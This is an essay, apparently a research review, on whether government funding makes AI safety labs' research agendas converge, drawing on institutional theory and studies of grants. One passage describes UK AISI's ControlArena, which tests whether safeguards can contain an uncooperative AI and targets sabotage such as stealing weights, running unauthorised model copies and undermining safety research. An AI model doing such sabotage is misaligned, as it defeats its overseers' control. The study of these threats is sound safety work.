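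In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving recalls believing at DeepMind that most of the safety work he cared about belonged inside AI companies. He now calls that a bad take. He thinks safety teams at companies tend to pursue a fairly narrow set of strategies, which he attributes to what companies are best placed to do, to cultural preferences and to "a dose of groupthink". This supports the normative account in one respect, since these teams narrowed without a government paying them to. But they also have the same resources, such as full access to the newest models, and would find similar projects convenient even without shared norms. Moving into government also led Irving to question DeepMind's outlook rather than bring it with him. He does have a reason to argue for independent research, because he is setting up an organisation to do it.

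### The profession has paymasters too

The AI safety profession has real norms, but donors paid to build the profession, and their money shaped those norms. This makes it difficult to claim that professions produce likeness and funders don't. Transformer reports that a small circle of donors connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, funds MATS and other training programmes. (Transformer's own main funder, Coefficient Giving, is part of that circle.) If donors pay to train people in the methods the donors favour, those people will go on favouring the methods after the donors have left.

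Mechanistic interpretability, which studies a neural network's internal parts to work out how it produces its outputs, shows how hard it is to separate the influence of funders from that of professional norms. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, considers the surge of interest in it misguided and blames the sentiments of Anthropic's leaders and "associated grantmakers". Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who work on interpretability themselves, also describe pressure from students. So many want to do this research that some academics in language processing have taken it up to advise them. Donors, an admired company and students all encouraged the same research, and there is no obvious way to tell how much each contributed.

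MATS began in late 2021, but governments didn't become large funders until 2023. To the extent that AI safety researchers already shared norms by then, government grants can reinforce the similarity between labs but can't have created it.

### The people who judge proposals

Peer review lets the profession's norms influence which research the government funds. Nobody seems to have published a count of the people who can review AI safety proposals, but Roytburg and Miller provide a rough guide. Among authors with at least two papers in their conference data, 1,233 had used only safety terms and another 2,328 had used both safety and ethics terms. That is enough to staff many panels, but the pool shrinks quickly once a funder needs someone who knows a particular method, isn't applying for the same money and hasn't recently worked with an applicant.

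Panels can also magnify a majority view. Suppose 7 of the 10 people qualified to review a call for proposals prefer a certain method and vote for proposals that use it. A randomly chosen panel of three will have a majority for that method 82 per cent of the time, and a panel of five 92 per cent. Two ministries that draw on the same ten people will then mostly fund the same method, even if their officials have never spoken to each other.

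Real reviewers are less partisan than this, and a funder can tell them what to value. UK AISI's grant programme has tried something similar. *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* deliberately concentrates on areas that its writers think the safety community underrates. But they belong to that community themselves, and a single list of favoured areas may steer labs away from the prevailing view but all in the same direction.

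### Published agendas

Governments can also try to influence researchers they don't pay. UK AISI's *Our Research Agenda* says that one purpose of publishing it is to "galvanise other research bodies" and to encourage others to fund the field. It is debatable whether this influence is coercive or normative, since a lab might follow the agenda in the hope of a grant or because it respects the researchers UK AISI has hired from leading companies and universities.

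UK AISI chose its priorities with a government's concerns in mind. It looks for risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, that the most advanced AI makes worse, and that a government body is well placed to reduce. This led it to six areas:

- cyber attacks
- dangerous uses of scientific knowledge
- other crime
- AI systems that act outside human control
- society's resilience as AI spreads
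- AI's influence over people

It also works on remedies, from safeguards against misuse to alignment. It doesn't publish its full methods and objectives, because some of the work is sensitive.

The agenda ranges from experiments on how chatbots persuade people to proofs in complexity theory, which leaves labs plenty of room to differ, but it is much narrower at the level of particular problems. For alignment, the team starts by sketching a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to use. It then looks for the steps that lack evidence and turns each gap into a problem that somebody could solve. One such problem is to find the circumstances in which a model would behave maliciously. The team hopes that interpretability researchers will work on it while others assume that a solution exists and continue with the rest of the argument. The approach can bring in people from other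 disciplines, who don't know AI safety's habits, but they all work on parts of the same argument. When it wrote the agenda, the team was concentrating on honesty and expected to broaden out later.

Software may spread methods more effectively than any list of priorities. UK AISI has released an early version of ControlArena, a set of simulated workplaces in which researchers test whether safeguards can contain an uncooperative AI. The institute planned to focus on four kinds of sabotage: stealing a model's weights, stealing secrets, running an unauthorised copy of a model inside the company, and undermining safety research. A lab that adopts the software saves months of engineering and also gets UK AISI's view of which threats matter. OpenAI and Anthropic have cited UK AISI's earlier AgentHarm test, which measures whether AI agents refuse harmful tasks, but a citation doesn't show that either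 company changed what it studies. No one has published a study of whether outside labs moved toward UK AISI's agenda after it appeared.

Singapore's government sponsored a broader exercise. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of a meeting of more than 100 people from 11 countries on 26 April 2025. A planning committee of eight, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, wrote a draft based on the International AI Safety Report and existing lists of priorities, including those of UK AISI, NIST, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Participants then commented over several rounds, in writing and in person. They included staff from the three companies, from universities such as Tsinghua and Berkeley, and from the British, Japanese and Korean safety institutes. Funders also attended, including Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy, and the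 UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency.

So UK AISI's priorities went into the draft, and three of its staff were among the contributors who commented on it. The finished document could then lend international support to priorities the institute already had. This is how one would expect professional norms to form, through repeated discussion among overlapping groups. It also means agreement between the document and a government's call for proposals isn't evidence that either influenced the other.

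The 2025 consensus document covers three areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring or intervening once they are in use. It concentrates on general-purpose AI and leaves out policy research, but it still includes many topics, such as benchmarks, forecasting and formal verification. Most technical labs could find their current work on the list, so it puts little pressure on them to change.

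*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is a little more selective. It identifies the directions that experts consider most urgent in each of seven policy areas, including cyber attacks, biological weapons and child safety, though these directions still number several dozen. Its writers hope that it will "inform research funding". It followed a meeting in May 2026 of more than 100 people from 13 countries. All eight members of the earlier committee served on the new steering committee of 14, and two of the previous year's writing coordinators returned as lead writers.

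The Singapore document also moves societal resilience from a subsection to a fourth main area. UK AISI has an area with the same name, and the two overlap, but much less than the shared name suggests. UK AISI mainly proposes to study how people and businesses are adopting AI and what large-scale risks follow, while the Singapore document covers tracking AI systems in circulation, responding to incidents and building infrastructure for AI agents.

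### Rival schools

People in the same profession don't always agree. Psychologists and economists have argued within their own disciplines for generations, and shared training can teach people to take sides. The best evidence of rival schools in this field is the divide Roytburg and Miller found between safety and ethics researchers.

They started with 102,329 papers and kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety terms or 102 ethics terms and that a language model then judged relevant. From these papers, they built a co-authorship network of the 4,564 researchers who had written at least two. They measured how often people collaborate within their own community and how many steps separate one researcher from another. Within five steps, 16.9 per cent of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher were connected, compared with 21.5 per cent when the safety and ethics labels were shuffled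 at random across the same network. The two communities are therefore modestly further apart than chance would produce.

The study's claim that a few people hold the communities together is weaker than it sounds. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58.0 per cent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. But the figure is still 52.9 per cent when the safety and ethics labels are shuffled, so most of the concentration comes from the shape of the network, in which a few prolific authors connect many of the others. The study also leaves out preprints, which many safety researchers rely on, and it measures who works with whom rather than what they study.

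Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared the titles and abstracts of 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers. As expected, the ethics papers dealt more with present harms and the safety papers more with future risks, but both communities were concerned about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. The ethics papers all came from two conferences. No peer-reviewed conference deals only with AI safety, so most of the safety papers came from the websites of 35 organisations and of individual researchers. Some of the difference in themes may therefore reflect where the papers came from.

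AI ethics has had two peer-reviewed conferences of its own since 2018, while AI safety has fellowships, forums and personal recommendations. If the professionalisation hypothesis is right and formal institutions make labs alike, ethics research should be more uniform than safety research. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's data are public, so somebody could check this by comparing the diversity of topics in the two sets of papers, allowing for differences in how the sets were collected.

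If each community has its own standards, the normative account predicts that a grant programme will make labs more like whichever community supplies its reviewers. A panel of safety researchers could reject fairness proposals in good faith because they don't address problems the panel considers important. Government-funded research would then become less varied through selection alone, even if no minister asked for this.

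## The cognitive account: uncertainty leads labs to copy one another

Suppose a researcher trained in a field far from AI safety and has never held a government grant. The profession's habits and funders' conditions have had little chance to shape her work. She still has to choose a project, and she can't tell which ones will matter, so she looks at what established labs are doing, assuming they know something she doesn't. If enough newcomers reason this way, labs converge even though nobody has asked them to.

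Copying is reasonable for each lab, which makes the cognitive account hard to dismiss. Reading a list of funded projects takes an afternoon, while trying out a research direction can take years. But copied choices carry less information than they seem to. If one lab picks a topic on a hunch and eight others follow it, a tenth lab sees nine labs on the same topic and may take them for nine independent judgements.

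### Uncertain means, ambiguous goals and visible models

DiMaggio and Powell hypothesise that an organisation will model itself more on others it perceives to be successful when it is less certain how to achieve its goals, or when those goals are more ambiguous. They also hypothesise that organisations in a field become alike faster when they can see few alternative models, or when their technologies are uncertain or their goals ambiguous.

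The word "perceives" matters because a lab can only choose which labs to copy by their reputation for success, which may be undeserved. The hypotheses about the field concern only how fast labs become alike, so a field with many visible models to copy could end up as uniform as one with few, but later.

AI safety labs face uncertainty about both their means and their goals. A lab that wants to detect deception may not know whether to read a model's internal activations or question the model, and it can't yet test its methods on the systems it worries about most. Its goals are ambiguous because researchers hold competing concepts of alignment.

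*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an older essay from inside the field, illustrates the disagreement over means. Its writer doubts Paul Christiano's mathematical approach because experiments have produced nearly all progress in deep learning, "often via dumb hacks and intuitions". The essay also calls mechanistic interpretability probably the most broadly respected direction in the field. If DiMaggio and Powell are right, newcomers who can't settle the argument themselves will choose the direction that others respect most.

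It is less clear that AI safety has few visible examples to copy. The Shallow Review lists hundreds of papers and posts, so anyone who looks will find alternatives. But a grant applicant probably looks at a much shorter list, the projects that the same programme has already funded. A new government programme that has made 20 awards gives second-round applicants only 20 examples, so copying may be strongest when a programme is young, though this is conjecture.

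### Copying others and never thinking of alternatives

The cognitive account contains two ideas that are easy to confuse. One is that labs deliberately copy one another when they are uncertain. The other is the sociologist W. Richard Scott's view that institutions rest partly on the categories and assumptions, some of them unconscious, through which people understand their situation. These make up the cultural-cognitive pillar, as it is often called, alongside the regulative and normative pillars, which roughly match coercive and normative pressure.

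Scott's table of the pillars, reprinted in Scott and Davis's *How Are Organizations Shaped by Broader Social-Political-Cultural Processes?*, may have encouraged the confusion between copying others and taking a practice for granted. For the cultural-cognitive pillar, it lists "mimetic" as the mechanism and taken-for-grantedness as the reason people comply. An applicant who drops a theoretical project for benchmark tests because last year's winners ran them is copying, and she knows what she has given up. Another applicant may never consider anything else, because he takes "experiment" to mean a benchmark test. DARPA's common tests seem to have started as a condition of funding and become a practice that researchers take for granted.

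A funder can influence deliberate copying by changing which winners people see, such as by funding a few unusual projects. This won't help much where researchers take a method for granted, because an open call can't select proposals that nobody thought of writing. Scott and Davis consider cultural-cognitive elements the deepest and the hardest to change, because rules and norms depend on categories that people already share. For example, a rule that every grant must include an "evaluation" only works if everyone agrees on what an evaluation is.

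Software can also make new proposals resemble old ones without an applicant deciding to copy anyone. Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants* (2026) describes a study by Dashun Wang, Yifan Qian and colleagues of proposals to the NSF and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). At both agencies, proposals with stronger signs of AI-assisted writing were more similar to work the agency had recently funded. Such proposals were four percentage points more likely to win funding at the NIH, but AI use had no significant relationship with success at the NSF. So applicants to the NSF moved closer to past winners without any apparent reward, which is hard to explain with a purely coercive account.

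However, the study measured how similar the texts were, and a chatbot may have made the prose more conventional without changing the planned experiments. Researchers with conventional ideas may also be more inclined to use chatbots. Qian says he can only speculate about why AI-assisted proposals did better at the NIH. He suggests that reviewers may favour incremental projects likely to yield several papers, and that chatbots may help applicants fit that template. Funded NIH projects with more AI involvement produced more papers, but not a larger number of highly cited ones.

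### The common, the prominent and the apparently successful

Haunschild and Miner (1997), in *Modes of interorganizational imitation*, distinguished three ways in which organisations that copy deliberately can decide whom or what to copy. In frequency imitation, an organisation copies very common practices. In trait imitation, it copies organisations with certain features, such as size or prestige. In outcome imitation, it copies practices that seem to have worked well for others.

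Haunschild and Miner tested this by studying how companies chose investment banks to advise them on 539 acquisitions between 1988 and 1993. They found all three kinds of imitation, each occurring independently of the others. But companies copied on the basis of outcomes only when the outcomes were highly salient. Uncertainty strengthened frequency imitation but only some forms of the other two.

Companies could see some outcomes of earlier deals, including the price. According to Stanford University, they more often picked banks associated with low premiums, meaning that earlier buyers had paid relatively little above the target's market value. But they sometimes picked banks associated with high premiums, which Haunschild attributed to those banks being well known and successful.

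Grant applicants are in a similar position because funders commonly publish the winning projects' titles, institutions and award amounts, but not the rejected proposals or the reviewers' reasons. Each kind of imitation can therefore fail in a different way.

The topic that appears most often on a programme's public list of awards may not be the one with the highest success rate. For example, a programme might have made 20 awards, 10 of them for interpretability and 2 for theory. An applicant who copies the most common topic will choose interpretability. But if the programme had received 100 proposals on interpretability and only 10 on theory, theory had the higher success rate, at 20 per cent compared with 10 per cent for interpretability.

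An applicant who uses trait imitation copies the winner from a famous lab. But the reviewers may have funded that lab for its staff, track record or computing power, which the applicant doesn't gain by choosing the same topic.

Outcome imitation sounds more promising, but it depends on which outcomes applicants can see. It may take years to learn whether a research project worked, while everyone learns of an award right away. If applicants respond only to salient outcomes, they will copy projects that won money rather than projects that succeeded. This is only a plausible guess, because it extends a finding about takeovers to a very different decision.

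Even widespread imitation could leave the field divided, if theorists copy prominent theorists and experimenters copy prominent experimenters.

### Is it really imitation?

There is some historical evidence that scientists follow crowds. Linköping University's *The origins of new disciplines in biology* describes a project that followed 22 branches of the life sciences in the US, the UK and Germany between 1750 and the twentieth century. Scientists and bureaucrats both treated success in the academic job market as the main sign of an area's future value, so attention, resources and prestige went to areas where competition was already most intense. This resembles frequency imitation, but in what people study rather than how they run their organisations. However, those areas may also have attracted competition because they were promising.

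The same problem affects much of the research on imitation. Barnett, Xiao and Zhou (2021), in *Competitive Exclusion versus Mimetic Isomorphism*, complain that researchers routinely observe organisations doing the same thing and conclude that they copied each other. One of their examples is a study that treats companies' decisions to drop the auditor Arthur Andersen after the Enron scandal as a sign of imitation. But Andersen was collapsing, so every client had the same reason to leave. Likewise, if a new model turns out to deceive its users and ten labs begin studying deception that month, they may all be reacting to the model.

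Barnett and colleagues used the same collapse for a better test. Andersen's clients hadn't planned to change auditors, but now they all needed a new one. Rivals should have chosen the same replacement if companies imitate each other, or avoided sharing one if competition drives them apart. In the data, rivals avoided sharing an auditor, and there was no evidence of imitation.

Choosing a research topic differs from choosing an auditor, because a company may worry that a shared auditor will give a rival access to its information, whereas labs publish much of what they learn. Still, labs compete for grants, and an applicant who repeats a past winner's project will be compared with a team that has a head start. The cognitive account tends to leave out this reason for labs to differ.

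### The streetlight complaint

Some AI safety researchers believe their field has already converged on similar work. The best-known complaint is *The Field of AI Alignment*, a December 2024 post by John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher. He compares the field to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but searches under a streetlight because he can see there. He thinks most researchers work on easy problems rather than the ones that must be solved for humanity to survive.

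His main explanation is selection, which he illustrates with two newcomers. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when people can't check. After a few months she correctly sees that she is getting nowhere and moves to governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a judge. He produces some small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. Neither has copied anyone, but the field fills up with people like Bob because funders can see that he is making progress and can't easily see whether it matters.

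Wentworth's other explanation is closer to the cognitive account, because it more or less describes people taking a way of working for granted. A third newcomer, Carol, glimpses the hard part of a problem, sees no way to approach it and flinches back to something easier. He thinks people like Carol usually don't reflect on whether the easier work helps, because their social circle treats it as useful. He blames recruitment through university effective altruism clubs, and wants the field to recruit people with roughly the skills of a physics postdoc, who would form a mostly separate community.

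Wentworth says he takes the bunching as given and won't argue for it in the post. He supports it with links to earlier essays and speculation about what researchers are thinking, so his post is testimony from one well-informed participant with strong preferences.

Later reviewers on the forum disagreed about the post's value. One pointed out that the field grows every year, and that this growth includes many approaches to agent foundations, theoretical work closer to Wentworth's own. The same reviewer said Wentworth was wrong about checkable facts, such as the technical background of MATS fellows, and that much of what he calls streetlighting is sensible prioritising of problems people can make progress on. This reviewer read most of the post as a complaint that other researchers have different taste. Another reviewer found many parts insightful, including the account of flinching, but objected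 to the idea that good research has to aim directly at solving one big problem, arguing that researchers with well-developed taste can also do great work by following their curiosity.

If some problems are easier to make progress on, many labs could choose them independently for that same good reason. The labs would be alike without having copied anyone, as Andersen's departing clients were. Wentworth allows that the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones, because the selection he describes would occur whether or not they were.

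### A study that uses imitation to predict grants

Ding and Bu (2024), in *Political Hegemony, Imitation Isomorphism, and Project Familiarity*, tried to quantify imitation among researchers. They mainly wanted to find out whether grants improve scholars' output. Simply comparing people with and without grants can't answer this, because those who would have published more anyway are more likely to win grants.

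They therefore used instrumental variables, which change a scholar's chance of getting a grant but affect the scholar's publications only through that grant. They chose three: holding a position in a body such as the NSF, the number of NSF training events at the scholar's university, and the number of earlier awards at the same university on the same topic. The last is their measure of imitation. They reasoned that scholars with successful colleagues nearby have someone to copy and are therefore more likely to win a grant.

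The data cover 9,501 lead researchers whom the NSF's social science directorate funded between 2000 and 2019, and 359,814 of their publications. Ding and Bu used a statistical model to sort the funded projects into 30 topics. They then estimated two equations:

F = α₀ + α₁I + α₂X + μ

P = β₀ + β₁F̂ + β₂X + ε

The first equation predicts whether a scholar has funding in a given year (F) from the three instruments (I) and from controls (X) such as gender, career length and university ranking. The second explains performance (P) using this predicted funding (F̂) instead of the scholar's actual funding. If the instruments are valid, β₁ is the effect of the grant.

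On this estimate, funding led to 2.8 more articles and about 16 more citations per article, but it did not significantly raise the prestige of the journals. The imitation variable had a small but statistically significant coefficient of 0.004 in the first equation. Ding and Bu take this to mean that the more grants a university has won on a topic, the more likely the next scholar there is to win one.

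The instrument isn't very credible. A university with a long run of awards in, say, linguistics probably has good linguists, shared data and lively seminars, all of which help a newcomer publish with or without a grant. Ding and Bu try to correct for this by excluding scholars who had written papers with a funded colleague and by controlling for the university's reputation and output. But a university's overall ranking is a poor guide to its strength in one of 30 topics. A statistical check found no significant conflict among the three instruments, but such a check can miss a flaw they share.

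The way they built the variable raises further doubts. They say it is reversed, so that a high value means few earlier awards, yet they interpret its positive coefficient as if a high value meant many. In their worked example, the University of Michigan's value for 2000 depends on how many awards it had won by 2019, so it includes awards made after the year it describes. And if the variable runs from 0 to 1, as their formula implies, going from the lowest value to the highest changes the chance of funding by only 0.4 percentage points.

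Even with a better instrument, the study couldn't show that researchers' agendas converged. Everyone in it won a grant at some point, so it has no data on scholars who copied a winner but never won one. Ding and Bu never observed anyone copying, and they took each scholar's topic from a winning proposal, so their data don't show whether the scholar worked on something else before. Their result could reflect universities that keep winning grants for subjects they are good at, a possibility they discuss.

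### What would tell the three accounts apart

The coercive, normative and cognitive accounts can all explain why two funded labs look alike, but they predict different things about which other labs will resemble them and what happens afterwards.

| Account | Labs that become alike | When the grants end |
|---|---|---|
| Coercive | Those that depend on the same funder | The likeness fades |
| Normative | Those whose staff trained together, whoever pays | The likeness remains |
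| Cognitive: copying | Grantees, and non-grantees that move toward visible winners | Labs follow the next visible winners |

One could test the normative account by comparing people from the same training programme who did and didn't go on to work with government money. Copying is harder to isolate, because a lab without a grant may be moving toward past winners' agendas to improve its own application. It would be better to watch labs that can't apply, such as foreign labs when a programme funds only domestic ones. Timing also helps, because a funder's preferences can influence applicants as soon as it publishes the call, but labs can't copy the winners until they are announced.

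The other half of the cognitive account is that labs take their methods for granted. Labs that had never thought of an alternative wouldn't switch methods when the winners changed, so testing this half would mean asking researchers which other methods they had considered and seeing whether they could name any.

Labs can also converge without copying, because a new model or a promising result can draw grantees and outsiders to the same topic. A funder could rule out much of this effect by comparing projects that narrowly won funding with projects that narrowly lost. Reviewers would have rated the two groups about equally, but only the winners would be public. If labs ineligible for the funding then moved toward the winners' topics and not the losers', before the winners had any results to show, copying would be the most likely explanation. Nobody appears to have tried this in AI safety.

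## The case that research agendas stay diverse

The coercive, normative and cognitive accounts all assume that a lab under pressure changes its research. But the lab might change only its paperwork, bargain with the funder, or decide it will win more money by differing from its rivals. The funder might also prefer grantees who disagree. Any of these would keep research agendas diverse even if governments funded most of the field.

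### Changing the proposal and keeping the experiments

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, explained why organisations look alike six years before DiMaggio and Powell did, and their explanation leaves more room for difference. They argued that organisations adopt the departments, job titles and procedures that society considers proper, because these bring legitimacy and money whether or not they help with the work. But official procedures are general, so they may not fit the particular work an organisation does. A mandated curriculum, for instance, may not suit a school's pupils. Enforcing it strictly would then make the teaching worse, but openly rejecting it would lose the school support. So the school keeps the curriculum on paper, leaves the teaching to teachers and avoids checking whether the two match.

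Decoupling is the separation of an organisation's formal structure from its day-to-day work. Meyer and Rowan expected it to produce organisations that resemble each other in formal structure but "may show much diversity in actual practice". If they are right, anyone who compares labs' proposals and management plans will overestimate how much the labs' experiments have converged.

Decoupling works only if outsiders don't look too closely. Meyer and Rowan thought they usually don't, because accrediting bodies and government agencies find it easier to take credentials and vague goals at face value than to inspect the work. Organisations make this easier by choosing goals they can hardly miss, as when hospitals promise to treat patients rather than cure them. A lab does the same when it promises to "advance understanding" of deceptive models.

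Meyer and Rowan list research and development units among the organisations whose output is hard to appraise, so research is a likely place to find decoupling. For example, a lab that proves theorems about when a trained system will pursue unintended goals might seek funding from a ministry that calls for work on securing AI agents. The lab could retitle its project, add a page on security, promise a workshop with industry and hire a part-time impact officer, while still proving the same theorems. Stanford's AI researchers did something similar in the 1970s, when DARPA's own staff wrote the military justifications for them.

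Milestones and published code make this much harder. A lab that has promised a working monitor for AI agents by month nine can't deliver a theorem instead. If it must also release the code, anyone can test the monitor, including rival labs. Meyer and Rowan's theory allows for this, because they placed organisations on a continuum from those judged by output to those judged by conformity, and thought that an organisation could move along it. Their example was American schools, which went from specific training under strict tests to vaguer services that officials judge by certification. A funder that replaces a narrative report with a score on a named test pushes labs the other way, towards being judged by output.

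Still, a lab's public code shows only the work it releases. A group of five might put two people on the monitor and keep three on the theorems. The grant would then have changed part of the group's agenda and left the rest as distinctive as before.

The convergence side's best answer is that organisations that only pretend to comply with outside demands tend to end up complying. Boxenbaum and Jonsson (2017), in *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, review four decades of research on the subject. In one study they describe, Lauren Edelman followed American organisations that set up equal-opportunity structures in response to employment law. Some of these structures were for show, but the people hired to run them tried to do their jobs, and practice eventually changed. In another study, members of law schools at first thought it acceptable to keep published rankings separate from their work,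 but later began to monitor their own work against the rankings. The theorem lab's impact officer could have the same effect if she asks for demonstrations to put in her reports and someone at the lab starts building them.

Boxenbaum and Jonsson also report that companies are reluctant to decouple when close ties to the government let officials watch them. This weakens the case for diversity, since the labs that depend most on a ministry probably have the closest ties to it. However, the same review cites evidence that strong coercive pressure makes decoupling more common, especially when organisations distrust whoever is applying it. Together, these findings suggest that labs will comply only on paper with a funder who demands a lot and checks little, but will change their experiments if the funder also checks their work. Most of the evidence comes from management practices such as executive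 pay, though, and an unused pay plan may be easier or harder to hide than an unwritten piece of software.

A lab can also comply completely without believing in the work. Patricia Bromley and Powell, whose argument Boxenbaum and Jonsson summarise, call this means-ends decoupling. Their example is a university that faithfully runs a system for monitoring quality while knowing that the system measures quality badly. A safety lab might honestly run every benchmark its funder asks for and privately think that the scores don't measure safety. Its experiments would then look like other labs' experiments, even if its researchers' opinions remained diverse. By the definition of convergence used here, the funder would have made the labs alike.

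### Bargaining, avoidance and refusal

Decoupling is only one way to resist. In 1991 the management scholar Christine Oliver set out five responses to institutional pressure: acquiesce, compromise, avoid, defy and manipulate. Boxenbaum and Jonsson note that essentially only acquiescence produces isomorphism. The table applies all five to a hypothetical group that studies how models generalise from their training, but whose ministry would prefer jailbreak benchmarks.

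| Response | What the group does | Effect on its agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiesce | Drops the theory and builds a benchmark | Moves to the ministry's topic |
| Compromise | Builds a small benchmark in return for a theorist's salary | Moves partway |
| Avoid | Presents the theory as groundwork for benchmarks, or finds another funder | Stays put |
| Defy | Refuses to apply and publishes a critique of jailbreak benchmarks | Stays put while other money lasts |
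| Manipulate | Joins the ministry's advisory board and gets theory into the next call | Stays put, and other labs may move toward it |

Manipulation doesn't necessarily help diversity. It protects the agenda of a well-connected group, but if the ministry then asks everyone for theory, the other applicants have to decide whether to acquiesce.

Oliver expected organisations to comply when they had more to gain by it, and to resist when several bodies made conflicting demands. Dependence on funders matters too. *The role of NGOs’ service delivery experience in developing relevant research agendas* (2017), a study of non-governmental organisations in Malawi, illustrates this with two organisations it calls Flint and Marl. Flint depended almost entirely on donors and had to delay or abandon several research ideas for lack of funds. Marl lived mainly on donations from the public and had considerable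 freedom to choose its research. With so few organisations, other differences between them could explain some of the contrast.

Researchers can create that freedom themselves by adding funders. In a Finnish doctoral thesis, Pulkkinen describes researchers who sought external money to gain some independence from both the main state funder and their university's managers. A government grant could therefore make a lab more independent if it previously relied on a single donor, but would make a lab with no other income less independent.

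Laudel's interview study *The art of getting funded* (2006) compared experimental physicists at Australian and German universities, where shrinking budgets had increased dependence on external funds. The physicists had developed strategies for choosing funders and adapting their research. These strategies differed between the two countries, because funding conditions differed, and between top scientists and the rest. A companion paper, Laudel's *The 'Quality Myth'* (2006), reports on interviews with 45 German and 21 Australian experimental physicists.

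Laudel's work supports the claim that scientists respond to funders in varied ways, but it doesn't show that their research is safe from influence. She found that adaptation affected the content of research, including its quality and how innovative it was. *The art of getting funded* extends the findings to other resource-intensive fields, which plausibly include any AI safety work that needs a lot of computing power. In a later handbook chapter, *Researchers' responses to their funding situation*, Laudel sorts responses into changing the resource environment, finding resources, using them in particular ways and adapting the research itself. She argues that all of these affect what researchers study and how. For example, a physicist who spends her time finding a more sympathetic funder keeps her topic but will get less done on it.

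Stronger evidence for diversity comes from the Netherlands. In *The freedom to set research agendas*, Leisyte, Enders and de Boer used 33 interviews in four university research units, two in biotechnology and two in medieval history, to study how government reforms affected their choice of problems. The units had largely kept their own agendas. Leisyte's thesis, *University governance and academic research*, used Oliver's typology to study units in the same two subjects at Dutch and English universities, and distinguished passive from symbolic compliance. According to a summary in ACA's *CHEPS* (2007), governance changes influenced research practices "to a certain extent", and all the units tried to keep their core activities stable.

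Terttu Luukkonen and Duncan Thomas (2016) use the term "negotiated space" for the room researchers keep for themselves. Within it, researchers continually balance the topics they want to pursue against the signals they receive from funders and universities. This space can grow or shrink over a career, so a lab that follows a ministry's priorities this year hasn't necessarily given up its own agenda for good.

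The Dutch result is limited as evidence against convergence. Leisyte and colleagues explain the units' behaviour by the paramount importance of academic credibility, meaning that the researchers resisted government partly because they cared more about what other academics thought of them. That is normative pressure, which can also make labs alike. The study shows that professional standing can outweigh government reform, but it doesn't establish how much the units resembled others in their own disciplines.

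Other interviews support convergence more directly. Health researchers in *How scientists interpret and address funding criteria* (2022) described continually watching for signs of what funders would favour. One advised against settling in a niche such as a rare disease, explaining, "You position yourself where the funding is." That researcher was acting as strategically as anyone in Oliver's scheme, but by moving toward the same topics as everyone else.

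Funders can also influence methods. One interviewee in *How are mathematical models and results from mathematical models of vaccine-preventable diseases used by global health organisations* (2021) said that funders were closely involved in setting up the models. A researcher in the same study complained that grant deliverables fixed the agenda in advance. Bargaining with funders is hardest when a lab has no unrestricted money. *Soft money, hard power* (2025) describes staff at a school of global health who felt that a grant had to cover every minute of their time. Some thought this attitude was spreading to institutions abroad through the school's networks.

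Interviews can mislead here because scientists like to think of themselves as independent, and even a candid one can't know what he would have studied with different funding. *Why Funding?* (2018), the introduction to a journal issue on research funding, concludes that studies of funding programmes have produced few general findings about how the programmes affect research practice. The interviews establish that scientists have options besides compliance. Finding out how often they use those options, and whether labs end up less alike as a result, would require comparing their research over time.

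### Novelty and rival demands

Even a lab that wants to please its funder may have good reason to work on something different from other labs. Reviewers look for originality, journals expect papers to report something new, and the second team to discover a failure in a model gets much less credit than the first. An applicant who proposes the same work as three other groups also has to compete directly with all three.

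Powell himself treats this as a gap in the 1983 article. His Bergen lecture lists sources of heterogeneity, including change that is itself institutionalised, such as innovation in science. If novelty helps make a lab look legitimate, the lab can conform by doing something new. The list also includes practices that nobody ever standardises and people of different rank who live by different norms. Powell doesn't seem to regret leaving all this out, since he thinks no one would have read an article that dealt with every complication.

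Outside research, competition has made some organisations less alike. Boxenbaum and Jonsson cite a study by Matthew Kraatz and Edward Zajac, who found that the programmes offered by American colleges became less alike as the field matured, because competition gave colleges a reason to differentiate what they taught. In another study, European film directors wanted to stand out but still needed the industry to regard them as legitimate, so they aimed to be just different enough to stand out. The study's term for this is "optimal distinctiveness".

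Optimal distinctiveness is also the best reply from those who argue that agendas converge. If ten labs each propose a new way to detect deception and all plan to test it on the same benchmark, a reviewer could honestly praise each proposal for novelty. But the proposals share a question, a measure of success and probably most of their methods. Reviewers usually reward small differences as novelty, so a field can have many novel proposals while its topics stay close together.

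Competition can even reduce the larger kind of novelty. Serrano Velarde (2018), in *The Way We Ask for Money*, cites evidence that researchers in competitive funding systems tend to fit their agendas to funders' programmes and avoid risky projects. In *How Competition for Funding Impacts Scientific Practice* (2024), 40 comments from researchers in several countries described funders steering what kinds of research were possible. Some respondents welcomed this as a way to direct science toward important problems, but most saw it as a threat to the best science. Researchers also suggested that larger and more applied fields were more likely to get money when funders stressed societal impact. A lab that wants to stand out is therefore safest doing so within a large, fashionable topic.

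Researchers also rarely face demands from a funder alone. Powell asked what happens when the three pressures conflict, for instance when different groups of professionals clash. In Britain, for example, Grove (2017) interviewed academics in a range of disciplines and found that their research was being pulled in competing directions by the Research Excellence Framework, the national assessment of university research, and by funders' growing insistence on showing practical impact. The two required different activities and skills.

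Professional norms can also slow the spread of a practice that conflicts with them. Boxenbaum and Jonsson describe research on mutual fund companies, in which firms with a strong group of financial analysts were slower to adopt index funds, a product that conflicted with the analysts' norms. An AI safety lab full of theorists might resist benchmark work for a similar reason. Powell adds that a practice that takes hold in one department can keep a different practice from taking hold higher up. Strong conformity inside each lab could therefore help keep labs different from each other, a possibility the original theory barely addressed.

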